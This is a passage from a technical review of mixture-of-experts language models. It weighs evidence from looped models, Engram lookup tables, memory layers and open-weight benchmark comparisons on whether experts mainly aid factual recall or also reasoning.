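In reading comprehension, unlike closed-book recall, the passage contains the answer, and the model has to find it and often combine several parts. Fedus and colleagues' two largest Switch models had shown a similar pattern on SQuAD in 2021. Both results fit the theory that experts do not increase how much information attention can move between tokens. Abnar and colleagues prefer the explanation that sparser models do too little computation per token when they answer, which also fits both results, but they call for further analysis to confirm it.

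Abnar and colleagues also let models write out their reasoning before answering, which adds computation without adding weights. MoEs gained more from this than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. A sparse model may therefore be able to make up for some of the computation it lacks per token by generating more tokens. They do not report results at equal loss for mathematical or symbolic tasks, so their comparison provides little evidence about GSM8K.

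Abnar and colleagues found that the best sparsity for a given total size rises as models get larger, which also conflicts with the finding that about 20 per cent of parameters should be active. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* attributes the conflict partly to short training, since Abnar and colleagues' models had up to 30 billion parameters and a budget of only 10²⁰ operations. A dense 30-billion-parameter model could train on about 0.6 billion tokens with that budget, so almost any increase in sparsity would help by allowing more text. The 20 per cent figure comes only from models of up to about 7 billion parameters.

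### More computation without more weights

Looping allows a more direct test of whether computation or storage limits reasoning. A looped model passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times, so it does more computation per token with the same stored weights. Chen and colleagues looped all but the first two and last two layers.

They fitted a formula for how much looping lowers the prediction error. It expresses the benefit of R passes as a number of extra active parameters:

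extra parameters = a × N × (1 − exp(−(R − 1) / b))

N is the number of active parameters in the looped block. For a dense model, a is about 0.37 and b about 1.4, so even unlimited passes help no more than adding 37 per cent more weights to the block would. Both values increase with sparsity. When the model has eight times as many experts as a token uses, a is about 0.73 and b about 2.8, so the limit roughly doubles.

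Chen and colleagues suggest that adding experts raises the limit because the router can choose different ones on each pass. They recorded the router's choices on 800 prompts. With eight times as many experts and eight passes, a token used about 1.7 times as many different experts per layer as in a single pass. Most choices were therefore repeats, but the later passes reached some new weights. Experts may thus contribute to a longer computation as well as store facts for retrieval.

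The researchers then compared two MoEs at equal training compute. One is an ordinary model with 0.6 billion active and 2.9 billion total parameters. The other has 0.3 billion active and 1.3 billion total, and they trained it to run its looped block five times. They also trained it to give a usable answer after every pass, so they could test it with fewer:

| Model | Passes | Computation per token | GSM8K | BBH | DROP | MMLU | TriviaQA |
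|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B active, 2.9B total | 1 | 1.0 | 42.9 | 29.8 | 39.7 | 46.9 | 39.8 |
| 0.3B active, 1.3B total | 1 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 18.6 | 23.0 | 29.2 | 18.2 |
| | 2 | 0.8 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 33.7 | 37.6 | 24.1 |
| | 3 | 1.1 | 41.0 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 41.6 | 25.6 |
| | 4 | 1.5 | 41.5 | 31.5 | 39.3 | 42.2 | 27.1 |
| | 5 | 1.8 | 41.2 | 31.8 | 39.0 | 42.2 | 27.0 |

With four passes, the smaller model and the larger one differ by 1.4 points on GSM8K, which is within chance on 1,319 problems, but the smaller model trails by 12.7 points on TriviaQA. Three passes match the larger model's computation per token more closely, and the smaller model again nearly ties in maths and trails far behind in recall. The result on DROP, which combines reading with calculation, resembles the one for maths. With about the same computation and less than half the stored weights, the smaller model nearly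 matches the larger one in reasoning but not in recall.

The smaller model's maths score is also higher than the fitted formula predicts. By that formula, five passes are worth only about 56 per cent of the looped block's weights, which would make the smaller model equivalent to one with well under the larger model's active parameters. The formula describes prediction error, so looping apparently helps multi-step problems more than prediction in general. Nakamura and colleagues found the same for a larger top-k, which also increases computation per token.

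The one-pass scores exaggerate the effect of looping. This model was trained to use five passes, and an ordinary model of the same size trained to use one might score much higher than 10.5 on GSM8K. The comparison with the larger MoE avoids this problem because each model runs the way it was trained to run.

Another weakness is that the two models trained on different amounts of text. Looping required more compute per token, so the smaller, looped model trained on about 3 trillion tokens and the larger one on about 6 trillion. Both had more than 2,000 tokens per total parameter, so neither was short of text for its size. But many facts may have appeared twice as often in the larger model's training text, and extra text had greatly improved recall in Nakamura and colleagues' longer run. Part of the gap in recall could therefore come from the text rather than from the missing experts. Training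 the looped model on the full 6 trillion tokens, at twice the compute, would show how much.

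## Replacing some experts with a lookup table

Unlike looping, which adds computation without adding weights, a lookup table adds weights that take part in almost no computation. In January 2026, Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University published *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, which describes Engram, a design that replaces some experts with a table of stored vectors. They expected the table to help with knowledge, but the gains on several reasoning tests were at least as large as those on knowledge tests.

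Experiments with experts can't easily separate storing information from calculating with it, because an expert does both, while a row of a lookup table only stores information.

### How Engram reads its table

Suppose the model has read "Princess of Wales" and is now processing the token "Wales". It first gives variants of a token, such as "Apple" and "apple", the same number, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent.

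The model then takes the last two tokens ("of Wales") and the last three ("Princess of Wales"). About 100,000 distinct tokens can form some 10¹⁵ sequences of three, far too many for each to have its own row. A hash function, a fixed arithmetic rule, therefore converts each sequence into a row number in a much smaller table. Unrelated phrases sometimes get the same row. To reduce the effect of these overlaps, Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, each with its own part of the table, and joins the 16 short vectors from the selected rows into one vector e.

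Up to this point nothing depends on the rest of the text. The last step does. The model compares e with the token's current vector h, its hidden state, which already contains information that attention has gathered from earlier tokens:

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

W_K is a learned matrix, d is the width, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result, α, is the gate. The model multiplies α by W_V e, a second learned transformation of the fetched vector, mixes in a little from neighbouring positions, and adds this to h. If the phrase doesn't fit the context, or the row belongs mainly to some other phrase, α can fall close to 0, so that the table contributes almost nothing. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, α was high at the ends of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

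A router chooses experts from the hidden state, so the same phrase can go to different experts in different sentences. Engram's row numbers depend only on the last few tokens, so every occurrence of "Princess of Wales" fetches the same vectors. The computer can also work out which rows it needs before it runs the first layer, which allows the table to sit in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed a dense 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8 per cent.

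### Dividing the inactive parameters

To compare the table with experts, Cheng and colleagues fixed both total and active parameters, and therefore the difference between them, the number of inactive parameters. They divided the inactive parameters between experts and table rows, and changed nothing else.

They did this at two sizes. The larger models had 9.9 billion total and 993 million active parameters, and the version without a table had 99 experts. As the table's share of the inactive budget grew, the loss on held-out text fell and then rose, with a minimum at about 20 to 25 per cent. At the larger size, loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 near the best split, which lowered perplexity by about 1.4 per cent. The smaller models had their minimum in about the same place. Even with 60 per cent of the budget in the table, and fewer than half the experts, the models predicted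 text about as well as those with experts only.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Meituan (2026) found a similar limit in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*. They used a simpler table that adds its vectors at the model's input, with no gate. They recommend using the table only once a model already has many experts, and giving it no more than half of all parameters. In a model with few experts, adding experts lowered the loss more than adding a table of the same size.

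### Four models with the same active parameters

Cheng and colleagues then trained four larger models on the same 262 billion tokens. All have 30 layers, a width of 2,560 and 3.8 billion active parameters. The MoE has two shared experts and 72 routed experts per layer, and each token uses six of the routed ones. The smaller Engram model has 55 routed experts and a table of 5.7 billion parameters, which it reads at layers 2 and 15. The larger Engram model also has 55 routed experts, but its table has 18.5 billion parameters. PopQA, like TriviaQA, is a closed-book test of facts.

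| Test | Dense, 4.1B | MoE, 26.7B | Engram, 26.7B | Engram, 39.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| CMMLU | 47.9 | 57.9 | 61.9 | 63.4 |
| ARC, challenge set | 59.3 | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| BBH | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| DROP | 41.6 | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
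| MATH | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

The first two columns show what experts add by themselves, at the same width and almost the same computation. They added 15.8 points on TriviaQA and 22.9 on GSM8K, removing 24 per cent of the wrong answers on TriviaQA and 36 per cent on GSM8K. The gain was larger on GSM8K by both measures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts mainly help recall. The MoE had only about 10 training tokens per total parameter, half the ratio at which maths scores peaked in Nakamura and colleagues' runs. The GSM8K gain does not contradict the decline they found, because they compared MoEs with each other, and a model with 30 experts might have done better still. The table includes only one MoE, so it cannot show whether the gains had already levelled off.

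Replacing 17 of the 72 experts with a table raised every score in the table above. The gain was 5.0 points on BBH, 3.7 on the ARC challenge set and 2.4 on MATH, compared with 4.0 on CMMLU. The results show a gain of 3.0 on MMLU, but the paper's abstract gives 3.4, which is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test. The 2.2-point gain on GSM8K is not much more than the standard error of the difference, about 1.9. The MATH gain is more reliable because that test has 5,000 problems.

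The lookup table is a memory, yet its gains are smallest on the purest tests of recall, at 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA. This is consistent with Jelassi and colleagues' finding that recall tracks total parameters. Both models have the same total, so replacing some experts with a table should leave recall about the same. The gain on BBH still needs an explanation, because the models also have the same width and number of active parameters.

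One possible cause, unrelated to lookup, is that each routed expert gets more training text. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert receives about 29 billion with 55 experts, compared with 22 billion with 72. Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that maths performance suffers when experts are trained on too little text. A model with 55 experts and no table would test this, but none of the four is built that way.

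### Does the table save depth?

Cheng and colleagues offer a different explanation. A transformer has to assemble a familiar phrase from its tokens before using it. In an example they reproduce from earlier work, the vector at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" stands for the country in the first three layers, for a title in the fourth and fifth, and for Diana herself only in the sixth. A table could supply the assembled phrase in one step and leave more layers free for reasoning.

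They tested this in two ways. First, they applied the model's output layer to the vectors at each intermediate layer to see how close the prediction already was to the final one. The Engram models' predictions were closer than the MoE's, especially in the early layers. Second, they measured how similar the vectors in the Engram and MoE models' layers were. Layer 5 of the smaller Engram model was most similar to around layer 12 of the MoE.

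Both results are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it. The similarity test used the last tokens of named entities, which the table handles best, so it may overstate the saving for ordinary text. Neither test shows that the later layers use the time saved for reasoning.

The placement of the table gives a more direct check. In a 12-layer MoE with a single table, Cheng and colleagues got the lowest loss with the table at layer 2 (1.770, against 1.808 without it), and deeper positions did worse. Qwen's developers repeated the experiment for their own models and found almost no such effect. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives these results for a table of fixed size added to the same MoE:

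| Position of the table | Loss | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 53.4 |
| Layer 2 | 1.541 | 64.0 | 37.3 | 57.6 |
| Layer 15 | 1.543 | 63.5 | 36.1 | 57.2 |
| Layer 25 | 1.541 | 63.3 | 36.3 | 55.7 |

A table at layer 25 cannot supply assembled phrases to the 24 layers before it. At most, it could remove their need to predict stock continuations. Yet it kept more than three quarters of the gain on both maths tests. On BBH it kept only a little over half, which is consistent with the depth explanation, but scores also varied by a point or more between neighbouring table positions. Saved depth may explain part of the improvement on reasoning, but it can't explain most of the improvement in maths in Qwen's models.

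Other evidence also supports the depth explanation. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019), a 12-layer transformer with one memory layer outperformed a 24-layer transformer without one. *Lngram* (2026) describes a table whose keys come from hidden states instead of token IDs, and also links better reasoning to better use of depth. Liu and colleagues found that their table's advantage over experts shrank in deeper models, as expected if such models have layers to spare. They prefer the simpler explanation that a signal added at the input fades as more layers add their outputs to it.

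### Switching the table off

After training, Cheng and colleagues ran the Engram model with the table's output set to zero. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44 per cent of their former values, with TriviaQA falling furthest. Reading comprehension scores fell only to between 81 and 93 per cent. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts, and that tasks that supply a passage rely mostly on attention and the rest of the network.

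The conclusion about storage goes too far. At 29 per cent of its former score, the model would get about 15 per cent on TriviaQA, less than half the dense model's score, although its remaining parameters, some 21 billion, have room for far more facts than that. The model had learned to work with the table, and removing it broke something the other layers depended on. If the table identifies who "Princess of Wales" refers to, and later layers supply the facts about her, switching off the table would make those facts unreachable even though the model still stores them.

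Results from the larger Engram model support the same conclusion. Its table is more than three times as big as the smaller model's, yet it scored only 1.1 points higher on TriviaQA. Cheng and colleagues think the larger model needed longer training, since its lead in loss was still growing when training ended.

The test also doesn't show how much disputed cases, such as maths problems, depend on the table. The model never trained without its table, so Cheng and colleagues expected noisy results on tasks that mix several abilities, and they base their conclusions on the tasks at the two extremes.

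### Memory layers

Engram can find an entry only by the exact preceding words. An older design searches by content. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024), a study from Meta, replaced up to three feed-forward layers of a dense model with memory layers that share one large store. Each entry has a learned key vector and a learned value vector. The model turns the token's hidden state into a query, finds the keys most similar to it, and adds up their values, weighted by similarity.

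Comparing a query with a million keys for every token would be slow. The memory layer therefore splits the query in two and compares each half with 1,024 half-keys. Every pair of half-keys defines one full key, so 2,048 comparisons are enough to search 1,048,576 entries.

Such a layer forms its query after attention has gathered information from the question, so it can in principle look up an answer by meaning, whatever the wording. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 32.6. With a million entries it scored 42.9, and with 64 million entries (about 137 billion extra parameters) it scored 62.1. Llama 2 7B, which had trained with ten times the computation, scored slightly higher, at 64.0.

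Berges and colleagues reported a wider range of tests at 8 billion parameters. After a trillion training tokens, the memory model beat the dense one by 4.5 points on TriviaQA, 3.4 on MMLU and 1.8 on Natural Questions. It led by 0.8 on HotpotQA, where answers require combining facts. On the two programming tests, it scored 1.8 points higher on HumanEval and 2.0 lower on MBPP. These results are consistent with storage helping recall most, but the tests included no maths word problems, so they provide little evidence about the kind of reasoning in GSM8K.

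The memory models also beat MoEs of about the same size and computation, by 11 points on TriviaQA at the 1.3-billion-parameter scale. This comparison is weak evidence because that MoE scored slightly below the dense model, whereas MoEs usually score higher. Berges and colleagues trained it with one routing method and tested it with another, which may have lowered its score.

### Two more tests at equal total parameters

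Engram's reasoning gains would be more convincing if other teams found them too. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in a lookup table, and a second model in which extra experts replaced the whole table. The Qwen team varied the table's share of the parameters in models of fixed total size and, like DeepSeek, got the lowest loss when that share was about a quarter. The figures below are changes in score when a table replaces experts. C-Eval and CMMLU consist of exam questions in Chinese.

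| | DeepSeek | Meituan | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of parameters in the table | 21% | 46% | 25% |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 69 | 290–450 | 300 |
| MMLU | +3.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| CMMLU | +4.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| C-Eval | +4.7 | +3.1 | −0.1 |
| BBH | +5.0 | +5.1 | −0.2 |
| GSM8K | +2.2 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

Meituan's result on BBH is almost identical to DeepSeek's, and its gain in school maths is negligible. Qwen's models show no clear benefit on any of these tests, although their loss improved.

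Longer training might explain why the gains disappeared at Qwen. Berges and colleagues saw their memory's lead on MMLU shrink from 8.8 points after 200 billion training tokens to 3.4 after a trillion, which suggests that a memory partly speeds up learning that would have happened anyway. But Meituan's models were trained on about as much text per active parameter as Qwen's and still gained 5 points on BBH. Another possible explanation is that the table helps most when the rest of the model is weak. Without a table, Qwen's model scored 65.7 on BBH, DeepSeek's 50.9 and Meituan's 38.5. This is only a guess, since there are just three teams and each used different training data.

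### Stored content in reasoning tests

At equal total parameters, a table adds no storage. The Qwen team also kept all the experts and added tables of increasing size, which tests storage more directly. They give the size as a multiple of the ordinary vocabulary of 250,000 tokens:

| Size of the table | Loss | C-Eval | CMMLU | BBH | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.585 | 66.9 | 68.1 | 53.4 | 59.2 | 32.5 |
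| 20× | 1.553 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 37.4 |
| 50× | 1.541 | 72.1 | 72.5 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 37.3 |
| 100× | 1.534 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 56.0 | 63.1 | 37.0 |
| 200× | 1.526 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 35.3 |

The smallest table raised scores on the two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, by about 5 to 6 points, slightly more than it raised the Chinese exam scores. This is strong evidence against the claim that storage helps only recall, since the rows add almost no computation. As the table grew tenfold, C-Eval gained another 3 points, while both maths scores fell by about 2. The drop on GSM8K is within the range of chance and the drop on MATH is only just outside it, so it is safer to say that maths scores levelled off. Jelassi and colleagues saw the same pattern when adding experts. These results are still consistent with the weaker claim that more storage keeps improving knowledge after it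 has stopped improving reasoning.

The early gain in maths may still come from recall, since word problems also draw on stored knowledge, including arithmetic. "7 × 8" is a sequence of three tokens, so a row of the table could hold a vector that makes the model more likely to predict 56. A model that retrieved this vector would make fewer arithmetic errors in a long solution without being any better at planning one. Scores based on final answers can't distinguish better recall from better planning.

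Tasks that put everything the model needs into the text are more informative, because stored facts are of little use in them. In one, the model must follow a chain of variable assignments through a long passage. Cheng and colleagues compared the MoE with an earlier checkpoint of the Engram model that had the same pre-training loss, after giving both the same extra training on long texts. The MoE scored 77.0 and the Engram model 87.2. The gain fits their suggestion that a table takes over recognising local phrases and leaves attention free to connect distant parts of the text. It would also be consistent with the graph bound, which limits how much information attention can carry but not how much of that capacity a model uses for neighbouring words.

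Adding a lookup memory can also reduce accuracy. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, added one to each of two existing Qwen models and tested them on laboratory protocols and chemistry problems. With the memory, Qwen3-8B put the steps in exactly the right order for 43 per cent of protocols, up from 39 per cent, while its accuracy on questions about protocols stayed at 60 per cent. Accuracy on those questions was also 60 per cent with fine-tuning alone, but only 39 per cent when fine-tuning was combined with the memory.

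## Facts and reasoning in released open-weight models

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers trained for an experiment. Open-weight models, whose weights are published for anyone to run, extend the evidence to more than a trillion parameters and to realistic amounts of training text. But released models with different numbers of experts nearly always also differ in training text, release date and fine-tuning. Comparing them can show whether the pattern from controlled runs holds in practice, but not that the experts caused it.

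### A test of obscure facts

The widest comparison of recall comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which set out to estimate the sizes of closed models from the number of obscure facts they know. A model can't work out the founding year of a small town from general knowledge, so one that reliably answers such questions must have stored the answers, and storing more of them takes more weights. To convert scores into sizes, Li first measured how recall rises with size in models whose parameter counts are public, many of which are MoEs.

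The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. A question in the easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, and one in the second asks who composed the *Enigma Variations* (Edward Elgar). A question in the fifth tier asks when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810), and one in the seventh asks which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). Another 345 questions name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li later removed 89 questions, nearly all because several people or places shared a name. A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers, and a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer.

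### Slope and R squared

Li tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted straight lines of the form

accuracy = a + b log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The slope b is the gain in accuracy from a tenfold increase in parameters, and the intercept a is the predicted accuracy at 1 billion. For dense models, the line predicts 24.5 per cent at 1 billion parameters, 39.6 per cent at 10 billion and 54.7 per cent at 100 billion.

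R squared measures how closely the models follow their line:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the score of model i, ŷᵢ is the line's prediction for it, and ȳ is the average score. If every model lies on the line, R² is 1. If the squared errors around the line add up to a third of the squared differences from the average, R² is about 0.67. Li fitted the MoEs twice, once by total and once by active parameters:

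| Models | Parameters counted | Slope | Intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 dense | All | 0.151 | 0.245 | 0.88 |
| 41 MoE | Total | 0.145 | 0.282 | 0.67 |
| 41 MoE | Active | 0.144 | 0.453 | 0.41 |

A tenfold increase in total parameters adds about 15 percentage points for both MoE and dense models. At 100 billion total parameters, the lines predict 57.2 per cent for an MoE and 54.7 for a dense model. Similarly, in the phone-book and trivia tests of Jelassi and colleagues, MoEs recalled about as much as dense models of the same total size. But an MoE with 10 billion active parameters has a predicted score of 59.7 per cent, which a dense model would need about 210 billion parameters to match.

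The fit may be looser for MoEs because they cover a narrower range of sizes, not because their recall depends less on size. Li's MoEs are mostly large, while the dense models include very small ones. With the same scatter around the line, a narrower range gives a lower R², because size accounts for less of the variation in scores.

The gap between 0.67 and 0.41 is more informative because both figures describe the same 41 models, but total and active parameters tend to rise together. The square roots of the two figures are the correlations with recall, 0.82 for total parameters and 0.64 for active parameters. If only total parameters mattered, active parameters would still correlate with recall, and a correlation of 0.79 between the two counts (on the log scale) would be enough to produce the whole 0.64. Li fits the two counts separately, so the results don't show whether active parameters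 help predict recall once total parameters are known.

The sample is also small, at 41 models. If the models were independent, the 95 per cent intervals would run from about 0.46 to 0.81 for total parameters and from 0.17 to 0.63 for active ones. But models from the same family share training methods and often training text, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Models from one developer

Li's results for individual models include a closer comparison, between models that Google released under the name Gemma:

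| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Dense | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Dense | 40.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Dense | 46.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dense | 47.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | MoE, about 4B active | 45.2% |

The MoE scored 12 points higher than the dense model that uses about as many parameters per token. It scored 1.8 points lower than Gemma 4 31B, a dense model of its own generation, while the difference in total size alone would predict a gap of about 1.2 points. The change of generation is unlikely to explain the 12-point difference, because Gemma 4 31B scored hardly higher than the slightly smaller dense Gemma 3 27B.

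Other models fit the rule badly. Llama 4 Scout, an MoE from Meta with 109 billion total and 17 billion active parameters, scored as Li's overall line predicts for a model with about 18 billion parameters. Li suspects that Scout refuses many questions it could answer, so its score may not show that active parameters determine recall. Nvidia's Nemotron 70B, a dense model, missed in the other direction, scoring like a model with about 490 billion parameters.

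Recall scores also depend on whether a model writes out its reasoning. Across 30 pairs of model versions with and without written-out reasoning, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, but the effect ranged from a loss of 11.0 points to a gain of 17.3. The largest gain was for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an MoE with 1.6 trillion parameters. Its weights presumably already held the additional facts, and the model failed to retrieve them when it answered directly.

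### How the questions were chosen

The way Li chose the questions may favour total parameters. Li sorted them into tiers using six models, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and placed each question in the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly. Li dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, reasoning that its answer was probably ambiguous. This removed about 15 per cent of the candidates.

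The ladder ranks models by total size. One step goes from Qwen 3 32B, a dense model, to Qwen 3 235B, an MoE with 22 billion active parameters. The rule removed any question that the dense model answered correctly and the MoE missed, although more active parameters might help on just this kind of question. Li found that the line barely changes when any one model is left out of the fit, but this check doesn't correct for the selection of questions. Removing these questions may have had only a small effect, since most questions were not near this step.

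The study has also had little independent checking. Li is its only author, and an AI coding agent carried out much of the programming, experiments and writing. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the results of an earlier version suspicious and found signs of hasty, unchecked code. They also noticed that the scoring in the code differed from that in the text. This greatly affected the estimates for closed models. GPT-5.5, for example, was estimated at 4.9 or 1.5 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule. Li then adopted the simpler scoring described above and removed the ambiguous questions.

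The revised version still has some inconsistencies. It announces the release of the full question set but elsewhere recommends keeping it private. It also lists gpt-oss-120b as a dense model, although OpenAI released it as an MoE with about 5 billion active parameters. Correcting that label would, if anything, strengthen the case for total parameters, because the model's score matches the line's prediction for 106 billion parameters.

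### Reasoning scores and release dates

Nobody has yet published an equally broad comparison of total and active parameters for reasoning. The nearest evidence is Li's analysis of scores that developers report for their own models. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, and it requires both knowledge and reasoning. Li first measured how well total size alone explains the scores on each test, and then fitted size and release date together to find the monthly gain at a fixed size:

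| Test | Models | R² with total size | R² of Li's test, same models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 points |

Model size explains much less of the variation in scores on GPQA Diamond than on obscure facts. Both results come from the same 30 models, so a difference in the range of sizes can't explain this. Release date matters far more. Among models of the same size, scores rose by about 24 points for each year of later release.

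Recall shows almost no such trend. A proposed regularity called the Densing Law holds that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If this applied to obscure facts, a model released a month later should gain as much as it would from the corresponding increase in size:

0.149 × log₁₀(2) / 3.5 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points a month

The slope for the 100 open-weight models with known release dates is 0.149. Li found a gain of only 0.13 points a month, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Developers have learned to get much more reasoning, but not many more facts, out of a given number of parameters.

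It is unclear why the trend is flat, since newer models usually train on more text, and more text greatly improved recall in Nakamura and colleagues' longest run. One guess is that released models are already trained far beyond the roughly 18 tokens per parameter at which that run started, so additional text brings fewer new facts. Another is that newer training mixtures devote more of their text to maths and code.

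Li used only total parameters and did not separate MoEs from dense models, so these fits can't show whether active or total parameters matter more for reasoning. Differences in release date can also make comparisons misleading. If an MoE is six months newer than a dense model of the same total size, the fitted trend alone would put it about 12 points ahead on GPQA Diamond.

### Small models for phones

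In *MobileMoE*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three MoEs at Meta small enough to run on a phone. They have 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 billion active parameters and 1.3, 2.8 and 5.3 billion in total. In each layer, a token uses four of 60 routed experts and a larger shared expert. Each model trained on about 6.5 trillion tokens before fine-tuning. For the largest, that is about 1,200 tokens per total parameter, roughly 60 times the ratio at which maths scores peaked in Nakamura and colleagues' runs.

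The researchers compared their models with released dense models on 14 tests, and ran every model under the same settings. They conclude that the advantage of MoEs is greatest on knowledge and reading. How far the largest model, MobileMoE-L, supports this depends on which dense models it is compared with. The table below shows its lead in average score before fine-tuning, first over Qwen3.5 2B and then over the mean of six dense models with 1.0 to 1.9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 2B:

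| Group of tests | Lead over Qwen3.5 2B | Lead over the mean of six dense models |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (4 tests) | +7.1 | +6.9 |
| Knowledge (MMLU, Natural Questions, TriviaQA) | +15.6 | +16.8 |
| Science (3 tests) | +6.0 | +7.6 |
| Reading (BoolQ, DROP) | +8.7 | +20.1 |
| Reasoning (BBH, GSM8K) | −10.0 | +16.8 |

MobileMoE-L scores much higher than Qwen3.5 2B on knowledge but lower on reasoning, as expected if experts act as a memory. However, its lead over the six dense models taken together is the same on reasoning as on knowledge. Qwen3.5 2B has twice as many active parameters as MobileMoE-L, which could help with reasoning, but dense models of similar size differ even more from each other on reasoning. On GSM8K, SmolLM2 1.7B scored 31.0 and Qwen3.5 2B scored 65.3.

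Chen, Huang and colleagues reach their conclusion by considering MobileMoE-L together with OLMoE, the older open MoE with 1.3 billion active parameters. OLMoE is good at trivia but did very badly on GSM8K before fine-tuning, which lowers the average for MoEs. Their scores for fine-tuned versions put that result in a different light:

| Model | Active / total | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
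|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileMoE-L | 0.9B / 5.3B | 58.1 | 54.9 | 55.7 | 77.6 |
| OLMoE | 1.3B / 6.9B | 62.3 | 54.1 | 12.3 | 49.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.5B, dense | 47.1 | 37.6 | 38.6 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2B, dense | 40.7 | 38.4 | 7.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.9B, dense | 32.6 | 28.1 | 65.3 | 61.3 |

OLMoE and OLMo 2 1B come from the same institute and use similar numbers of parameters per token. Before fine-tuning, OLMoE led by 15 points on TriviaQA and trailed by 26 on GSM8K. After fine-tuning, it led by 16.5 points on TriviaQA and by a negligible 2.2 on GSM8K. The earlier GSM8K gap therefore probably reflected how much training on maths problems each model had received, rather than a limit that the MoE design places on reasoning.

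MobileMoE-L also overtook Qwen3.5 2B on GSM8K after fine-tuning. It still trailed on BBH, 40.1 to 45.2, so Qwen kept some of its advantage in reasoning. But fine-tuning alone added 22 points to MobileMoE-L's GSM8K score without any change to its experts, so a difference of that size between two released models is weak evidence about their architecture. The MoEs' advantage in recall is more robust. Both scored higher on TriviaQA than all three dense models in the table, before and after fine-tuning.

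Before settling on this design, Chen, Huang and colleagues varied only the number of experts. They trained models with 1 to 32 full-sized experts per layer and the same active parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. Loss fell as they added experts, but only slightly beyond eight. In the smallest models, final loss was higher with 32 experts than with 16. They measured only text prediction in these runs, so the results don't show whether recall and reasoning would level off at different numbers of experts.

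### Long answers at equal computation

Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so the compute needed for an answer depends on the number of tokens generated as well as on the active parameters. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) accounted for both in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*. They ran 19 open models on GSM8K, MATH500 (500 competition problems), GPQA Diamond and two mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025. Each model answered every question once, with length limited only by its context window.

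They estimated the number of arithmetic operations used to produce each answer. In MoE layers, they counted only the operations in the router and in the experts that each token used. They then plotted accuracy against average computation and looked for the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which every more accurate model uses more computation.

MoEs from the Qwen and GPT-OSS families led this frontier, most clearly on GPQA Diamond and the two competitions. On GSM8K and MATH500, accuracy levelled off at moderate amounts of computation, which left less room for differences. The researchers attribute the lead to the longer reasoning an MoE can generate with the same amount of computation. At roughly two operations per active parameter per token, 10¹⁴ operations produce about 1,700 tokens from a dense model with 30 billion parameters, but about 17,000 from an MoE with 3 billion active ones.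 Attention reduces this advantage in practice, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the length.

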